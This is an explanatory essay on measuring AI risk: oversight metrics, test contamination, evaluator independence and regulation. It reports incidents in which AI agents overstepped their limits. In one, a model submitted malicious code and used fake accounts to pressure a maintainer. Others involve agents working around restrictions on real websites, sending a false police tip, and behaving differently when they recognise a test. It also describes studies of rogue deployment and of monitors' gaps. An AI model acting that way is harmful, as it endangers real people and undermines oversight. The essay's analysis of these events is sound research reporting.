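Faster research is more dangerous if people can no longer follow it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose 14 metrics that cover oversight as well as speed. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Five of their proposals show the range:

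| Metric | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices also affect it |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether they still check the AI's work | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-produced work, at each level of human review | How many errors escape | Companies must label and follow each piece of work |
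| Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches | How good the monitoring is | The models are following orders to misbehave |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much depends on the AI's judgement | Each team has its own permissions |

Chan and colleagues expect the metrics to be most useful together. For example, if AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work increased, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. They also want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study.

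None of these numbers has an agreed danger level. Many also depend on records that only the developer holds, and some would reveal commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

### Harmful conduct in tests

Propensity, or what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, affects whether it would attempt harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, obtained evidence of propensity by accident in July 2026. It had set AI agents a security puzzle that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its staff had left internet access on and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do at their best.

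On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. Staff found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI reports that nobody was harmed.

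Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. If both organisations counted in the same way, only one of the other models' 79 runs involved such actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) counts individual actions instead, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

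The 21% comes from a puzzle that called for hacking, with the filters removed. Most users don't set such tasks or remove the filters, so 21% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. Nobody knows how to convert the rate in one setting into the rate in another.

AISI then reran the event under controlled conditions, which is rarely possible after an accident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of the original test and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

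These replays weaken the most comforting explanation, that the model mistook real people for part of an exercise, but they do not give a stable attack rate for comparing models. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the attack had become less common across its models over time, but could not identify a single cause in their training.

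Comparisons within one test have the same problem. In a separate set of tests, AISI found that an early version of Mythos was about twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way, whereas the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might behave differently in others. A high rate of misconduct in a realistic test is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety. This differs from capability tests, where a low score is more useful than a high one.

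### Counting incidents

Incidents outside safety tests avoid the artificial setting, but somebody has to notice and report them before anyone can count them:

reported incidents = number of uses × harmful acts per use × share detected × share reported

If a company improves its monitoring so that it detects half of all harmful acts instead of a tenth, it will find five times as many incidents with the same models. A rising count may therefore mean that the models are more dangerous, that people are using them more, or that companies are finding and disclosing more of the harm.

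In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

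One of these cases shows that incidents can be counted late. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable, so a count of July's incidents made in August would have missed it. Monitoring at other companies has gaps too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it.

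Public databases cover more companies but depend on what becomes news. The non-profit AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses, mostly from the press. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The total includes faked images and faulty chatbots as well as more serious failures, and the use of AI also grew that year. The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but its total is a poor measure of how likely a catastrophe is.

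Chan and colleagues propose a narrower measure, which would count AI systems' attempts to subvert a company's own research and record the severity of each. Companies would first have to agree on what qualifies as an attempt and build ways to detect one. Even then, the count would leave out the most worrying attempts, those the models managed to hide.

### Expert probabilities

Some researchers ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is, which covers all five premises at once. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%, and the mean was about 16%. Another group of respondents, asked only about such an outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this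 narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Either the wording or chance differences between the groups produced a gap of five percentage points, as large as the first median.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. Most of those events were only months or a few years away, so their record is limited evidence that they can estimate this risk well.

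The institute then brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and paid them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The first figure is about 167 times the second. The two groups' probabilities would differ by that much if they differed by a factor of 3.6 on each of four premises.

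One of the questions that divided the two groups most was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups agreed that the result of this capability measurement would matter, but they expected it to close only a small part of the gap between them, because much of their disagreement was about how the world would respond and how long everything would take.

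Unlike the astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4, AI researchers have no shared model they can use to find out why their estimates differ, and some have not met the arguments that others rely on. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and resist shutdown. Averaging the experts' estimates gives a single figure but not a shared model. All these surveys also predate the AI models and incidents of 2026.

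### Does capability set the pace?

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly capability turns into effects on the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They do not assume that such automation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

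On this view, a chart of capability scores leaves out much of what determines the danger. Organisations decide what AI systems may do, and they can add safeguards or prepare for failures as they adopt the systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Evidence from inside the companies gives them some support. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, and METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks.

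The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats capability trends, especially in AI research, as the central warning. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent this, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. At OpenAI, the median researcher went from using coding agents modestly to using them daily in less than eight months. The events of July 2026 also suggest that a model can act against outsiders before most organisations have adopted it.

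Small changes in the assumptions behind such forecasts can move their dates a long way. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a revised model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous forecast, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Less than a year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the original scenario. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of the compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

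Measurements of the research speed-up therefore bear on this dispute more directly than general capability scores. If the speed-up spreads to open-ended research and keeps growing, the case for waiting on slow institutions becomes much weaker. If it stops at tasks with checkable answers, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were right about the main constraint. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's bottleneck analysis, so neither side can examine the evidence for that finding.

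## Does measuring AI change what is measured?

AI developers respond to measurement. They know which tests customers, investors and regulators look at, and they train and choose their models with those tests in mind. A score can therefore rise while the ability or safety it is meant to measure stays the same. By contrast, the readings at Halley did not affect the ozone there, and astronomers revised the impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4 without affecting its orbit.

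People could also change their behavior in response to some of the ozone measurements. Governments reported close to zero CFC-11 production while factories made the chemical illegally, and only measurements of the air revealed the illegal production. AI test scores are more like the production reports than the air measurements, because the companies under scrutiny can influence the scores.

### The measurement trap

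Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology) that AI tests are part of the system they are supposed to judge. Competition drives companies both to build better models and to do well on the tests. Schools that teach to the test have the same problem, as do software firms that reward programmers for writing more lines of code.

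Gasser and colleagues' closest comparison is with Volkswagen, whose cars controlled their emissions properly only during laboratory tests. An AI developer could also deliberately pass a test while ignoring the purpose of the rule behind it, but they think the greater risk is that this happens without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a model can learn behaviour that suits the tests. Frontier models can recognise some tests and may behave differently in them.

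An outside laboratory that tests a finished model does not change its parameters, so the essay overstates how directly testing changes models when it describes them as adapting during evaluation. The adaptation comes when the developer trains the next version on similar tasks, or builds several versions and releases the one with the best scores. Developers could choose otherwise, although a company that ignored the tests would look worse than its rivals.

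Gasser and colleagues also compare AI oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The contractor's testing equipment was out of adjustment, and nobody had made an effective independent check. This comparison fits less well, because the mirror did not adapt to the test. Once engineers knew the error, they could design optics that corrected it permanently. If evaluators corrected an AI test, developers would adapt to the new version.

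### Goodhart's law, with numbers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once people or systems aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975, writing about monetary policy. His original claim, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) report it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

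Some of the effect appears even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

where quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the error averages zero. The average quality of all the models with a given score is then:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one-half, so on a test with an average of 50, models that score 80 have an average true quality of 65. The other 15 points are luck, such as questions that happened to suit them.

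Choosing the top scorer from many models makes the error larger. If quality averages 50, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 10, the top scorer among 100 models typically scores about 85, but its true quality averages about 68. The model with the highest true quality is typically at about 75, and it often isn't the top scorer. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests using one test to choose a model and a second, with independent errors, to estimate its quality. The chosen model would score about 68 on the second test.

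Suppose developers start training for the test, with varying success, and this doubles the standard deviation of the error to 20. The error's variance rises from 100 to 400, and the fraction falls to 100/500, or one-fifth. A model that scores 30 points above the average is then only 6 points better in quality. The average score also rises, which spoils comparisons with earlier years.

In this simple case, a higher score still means a better model on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign form of the law. The link between score and quality weakens among the highest scorers, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it weakens extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the quality's, score and quality stay clearly correlated until one looks only at roughly the top four in a million. If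 errors are occasionally enormous, however, pushing the score higher can make the true quality worse.

Researchers have seen something similar in training. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they trained language models to get high marks from one scoring program and used a second program to represent the true goal. As training went on, the second program's marks rose at first and then fell, even though the first program's kept improving. Simple random error cannot produce a fall, so some other mechanism must have been at work. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which often occur together:

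| Mechanism | What goes wrong | How it might look in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The best of 100 models is worse than its score suggests |
| Extremal | A relationship that held for ordinary scores fails at very high ones | A test that once separated weak programmers from good ones now rewards guessing what the marker wants |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that does nothing for the goal | A developer trains a model on leaked answers |
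| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A developer makes a model cautious only in safety tests |

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Test questions often leak into training data because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, according to Gasser and colleagues. The best-documented case since then is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

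SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. Tests that the model has not seen then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to quote scores on it whenever they released a frontier model.

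By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

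- In 49, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix did not need. One would accept only a solution containing a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems it found are 16.4% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified*.

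Faulty tests can lower a model's score, and leaked answers can raise it. To look for leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official solutions and had it question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's model did this for one problem after GPT-5 gave it only the problem's identification code. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but the finding is more credible because OpenAI's own model had the same fault.

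OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on it. Because some faults lowered scores and others raised them, nobody can say how much of the six-point rise was real progress.

A co-creator of SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News that the top score was 93.9%. A model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones, which OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible, would score 83.6%. If the test was unchanged, the top model must therefore have passed more than 50 of those 82. Either the model had details that the problem descriptions left out, or the engineers had been too pessimistic.

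A fix can also pass the tests without being useful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the 12 projects reviewed AI agents' fixes that had passed the tests, and would have rejected many of them.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the tasks unpublished is the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI recommends privately written tests such as GDPval, for which experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the answers. Making and marking such tests costs far more than collecting old bug reports and marking the fixes by computer.

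Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. METR and Epoch AI could examine SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but readers of a secret test's scores have to trust the people who wrote it. Tests also don't stay secret indefinitely, because most frontier models run on their developer's computers, and the developer receives the questions whenever someone tests the model.

A compromise is to publish the questions behind a password, or with a distinctive string of characters that developers can use to filter them out of training data. This works only if developers cooperate. OpenAI now recommends a newer public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has found leaks there too, but they are rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

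Evaluators can instead replace tests before developers have had long to train for them, but then they lose the long record. The Halley readings were persuasive because observers had measured the same quantity in the same way for more than 25 years. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. Improving how a test is run can also make new results incomparable with old ones. When Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose so much that its standard graph now omits all earlier results. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, it found that the main obstacle was a shortage of benchmarks that covered enough generations of models.

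METR faced the same problem when it revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some had been confusing or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. At Halley, Shanklin could run the old instrument beside the new one because both still worked. Developers could allow similar comparisons by preserving old models as reference standards. In its progress report for February, METR already described the revised tasks as "nearly saturated".

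Using several measures makes it harder to do well by training for one of them, and also reduces random error. In the example above, averaging two tests with independent errors would raise the fraction from one-half to two-thirds, and averaging four would raise it to four-fifths. The benefit shrinks if the same leak or training inflates all the scores.

Gasser and colleagues want several measures for a different reason, and they oppose combining them. A company that screens job applicants with AI, for example, might separately check how well the system identifies suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicant. An average could hide a decline in one result behind a gain in another. But separate results give the public no single number to follow. Politicians could understand a picture of the ozone hole at a glance, but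 when some figures in a table improve and others get worse, each side can quote the ones it prefers.

Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major test should expire on a set date unless someone has shown that it still works. Reviewers would look for signs that it no longer does, such as a sudden run of near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, or gains that do not appear in real use. This would stop regulators from relying on an obsolete test out of habit. But someone has to pay for the reviews, and regulators could not enforce a rule tied to an expired test until a replacement was ready. Companies that expect to fail a test would also have a reason to dispute its renewal.

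Regulators could also monitor AI systems in real use, much as testers can drive a car on the road to check its emissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on this in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. They divide the work into six kinds of monitoring:

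- whether the system still does its job
- whether the service stays reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the law
- what its large-scale effects are

Experts at the workshops often did not know what to measure, or what to do when they found something unusual. Useful monitoring may require reading private conversations, and companies that supply a model often cannot see what their customers do with it. Rao and colleagues also found that a method developed for one use may not work for another, which makes it difficult to set a common standard.

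The behaviour of an AI system depends on what its users ask of it, whereas a car gives off the same gases whoever is driving. Monitoring starts only after release, so it is better at detecting frequent small failures than at preventing a rare disaster. Gasser and colleagues add that companies and models can adapt to monitoring too, so it needs regular checks.

### Can a trend survive when scores do not?

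The best evidence against the view that AI measurements inevitably decay is METR's time-horizon trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, many models' horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old results for the three earliest models and kept most of the tasks.

In the revision, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the change raises yearly growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats this faster progress as the revision's most important news and puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues found about the same doubling time in November using new, harder tasks. ErnestScribbler also found the trend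 robust to errors in the human times, but with the same tasks.

Training for the tests leaves the trend accurate if it inflates every model's score by the same proportion, but exaggerates the trend if the inflation grows over time. Suppose the true horizon quadruples in a year, doubling every six months, while the ratio of the measured horizon to the true one doubles. The measured horizon then grows eightfold, doubling every four months. Changing the tasks would not reveal the error if developers had trained for the new tasks just as heavily.

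A better check is a kind of test that developers have not trained for. On WeirdML V2, Epoch AI did not find the acceleration that it found on its other measures. This is a reason to suspect that inflation has grown, but the data are too sparse to show how much. Companies' safety frameworks also require knowing how capable a particular model is now, which even an accurate growth rate would not show.

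## Who could measure AI so that rivals accept the result?

People who dislike a measurement look for reasons to reject it, and critics of AI test results can usually find some. AI companies own the models, decide which outsiders may test them, and often control what the testers publish. A rival company or a foreign government would want five conditions to hold before it accepted a score:

| Condition | An older example | AI in late 2026 |
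|---|---|---|
| The people measuring do not depend on the party they measure | Consumers Union tested milk because it did not want to rely on the agency that made the bombs | Some evaluators refuse company money, but all need permission to see inside a company |
| They can reach the thing they want to measure | Anyone can point a spectrophotometer at the sky | Anyone can test a released model, but very few outsiders have tested unreleased ones |
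| They publish their methods | Chemists described how they separated strontium from milk | Common for public benchmarks, patchy for work inside companies |
| Others repeat the measurement | Three centres calculated the path of 2024 YR4 from positions the Minor Planet Center had published | Rare |
| Everyone checks their instruments against a shared standard | Laboratories counted samples with a known strontium-90 content | No accepted standard exists |

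### METR's money and access

METR probably has more access to AI companies than any other independent evaluator, and it relies on donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, and in August 2026 METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. *Why donate?*, also from METR, states that METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

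Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from either company and gives donors no control over its findings. The policy is designed to fit AEF-1, a standard that requires outside evaluators to disclose how they handle conflicts of interest.

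An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies may also be tied to the industry indirectly, through donors who grow richer when AI shares rise. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings.

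Until recently, METR had limited access to the models it assessed. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) had ten business days to send the model tasks and read its reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR was unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. A sceptic could fairly object that most of the numbers came from the company being assessed.

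Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should hold no shares in the company they assess. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture.

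METR's two assessments of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much an evaluation depends on the evaluator's access. On 23 September, with ordinary access and some information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. When it published that judgement in November, it directed readers to its longer study inside the company, which drew on far more internal information.

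Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Work done inside a company is hard to repeat. A second team could rerun a benchmark, but it could not easily repeat eleven weeks of interviews and reading, and it would first need Anthropic to grant it access.

### Redactions and the request from Parliament

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the company's redactions justified on balance. A year later, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study of research speed. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the full version.

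Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing material. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was too commercially sensitive to share, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material but did not stop the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

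Byrne's distinction is sound, though every extra reader is another possible source of leaks. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March 2026 that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May somebody had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

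### Is METR a real check?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

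Bot Mutiny reports that, in the study of Anthropic, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR has nonetheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR said that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR later revised the review to match the company's planned corrections, but it recommended that people read the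 original first, which covered the report as Anthropic had initially sent it.

Gyges is therefore more convincing about evaluators' authority than about their willingness to disagree with companies. METR can tell the public that a company's argument is weak, but it cannot demand a document or delay a release.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has government backing but also depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Financial Times first reported this, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, then faced questions about it in Parliament.

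Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, gave a calmer account in a written answer on 3 December (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). He wrote that AISI maintains strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the world's most capable models before release. Both accounts can be true, since a voluntary arrangement can work for most models and still fail for the most important one at the time.

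AISI's independence from Parliament has also caused friction. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that AISI had left the committee's July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Foreigners have particular trouble judging American tests because the Trump administration has not published its AI security framework. Semafor reports that organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release, and that some people in Britain fear Washington will become the only place where anyone reviews frontier models.

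The European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described it beforehand as the first regulator with binding authority over frontier AI. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that wants to sell in Europe would find it harder to refuse such a request than a voluntary one from the UK.

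### Models that outsiders have not seen

Companies use new models internally before they release them, and the strongest may stay inside for months. Anyone who tests only released models is therefore measuring an earlier frontier. Delaying a release for safety lengthens this lag. David Reed asked the British government about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The pause protects the public from the model but also keeps it out of public tests.

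METR tried to look behind this barrier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls the report the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

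METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust against serious attempts to find and stop it. METR expected that agents would be able to make one considerably more robust within months.

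The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But any of them could have left the exercise without METR disclosing it. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also let participants remove private information, mentioned this only when it thought the removal mattered, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

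A careful assessment also takes time. METR studied the models between 16 February and 16 March and published in mid-May. If time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, those of the leading models would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 in the two months between the end of the study and publication.

### Chinese models

No Chinese company took part in METR's exercise, and China does not belong to the international network of government AI institutes. Outsiders can still test many Chinese models, because the developers let anyone download the parameters. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American models CAISI tested.

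Chinese officials have reason to doubt that result because the Commerce Department also promotes American industry. But a laboratory in Shanghai could check the result by downloading the same model and repeating the tests, if CAISI gave enough detail. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested American models, evaluating them alongside Chinese ones in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

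Measurements of open models therefore come closest to being repeatable by a hostile party. Measurements of closed models are harder to repeat, because the developer can change or withdraw the model or refuse a customer. A Chinese company that publishes one model may be using a stronger one privately, as its American rivals do, and none of the evaluators described here has a right to inspect the private model.

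### Who gains from the numbers?

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger, suspecting that strict rules would burden smaller competitors and that talk of enormous power attracts investors. When Amodei set out his plan for legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, and no outsider can check such a figure.

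Companies are also accused of the opposite, playing the danger down. For example, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that METR, which had read the less certain private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, it also described its central estimate in the private version as more likely too high than too low.

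These accusations are compatible, because claims about capability and claims about risk are separate and made to different audiences. A company can profit by telling investors that its models are extraordinarily capable and telling regulators that it has the risk under control. It is probably most tempted to reassure when a model nears a threshold in the company's own rules, because crossing it brings immediate burdens that competitors do not share. It is more tempted to alarm in general statements about the future, which have few immediate consequences for it.

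A motive to misreport a number is a reason to check it, but the number may still be right. The US Public Health Service belonged to a government that was testing bombs, yet its average for strontium-90 in milk was within about 5% of Consumers Union's. A company could reduce suspicion by naming the indicator, the method and the publication date in advance, so that it could not choose the most convenient figure afterwards.

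### Audit and reporting laws

American states have begun to require disclosure, but only Illinois requires outside audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which Congress has passed.

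| Law or proposal | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
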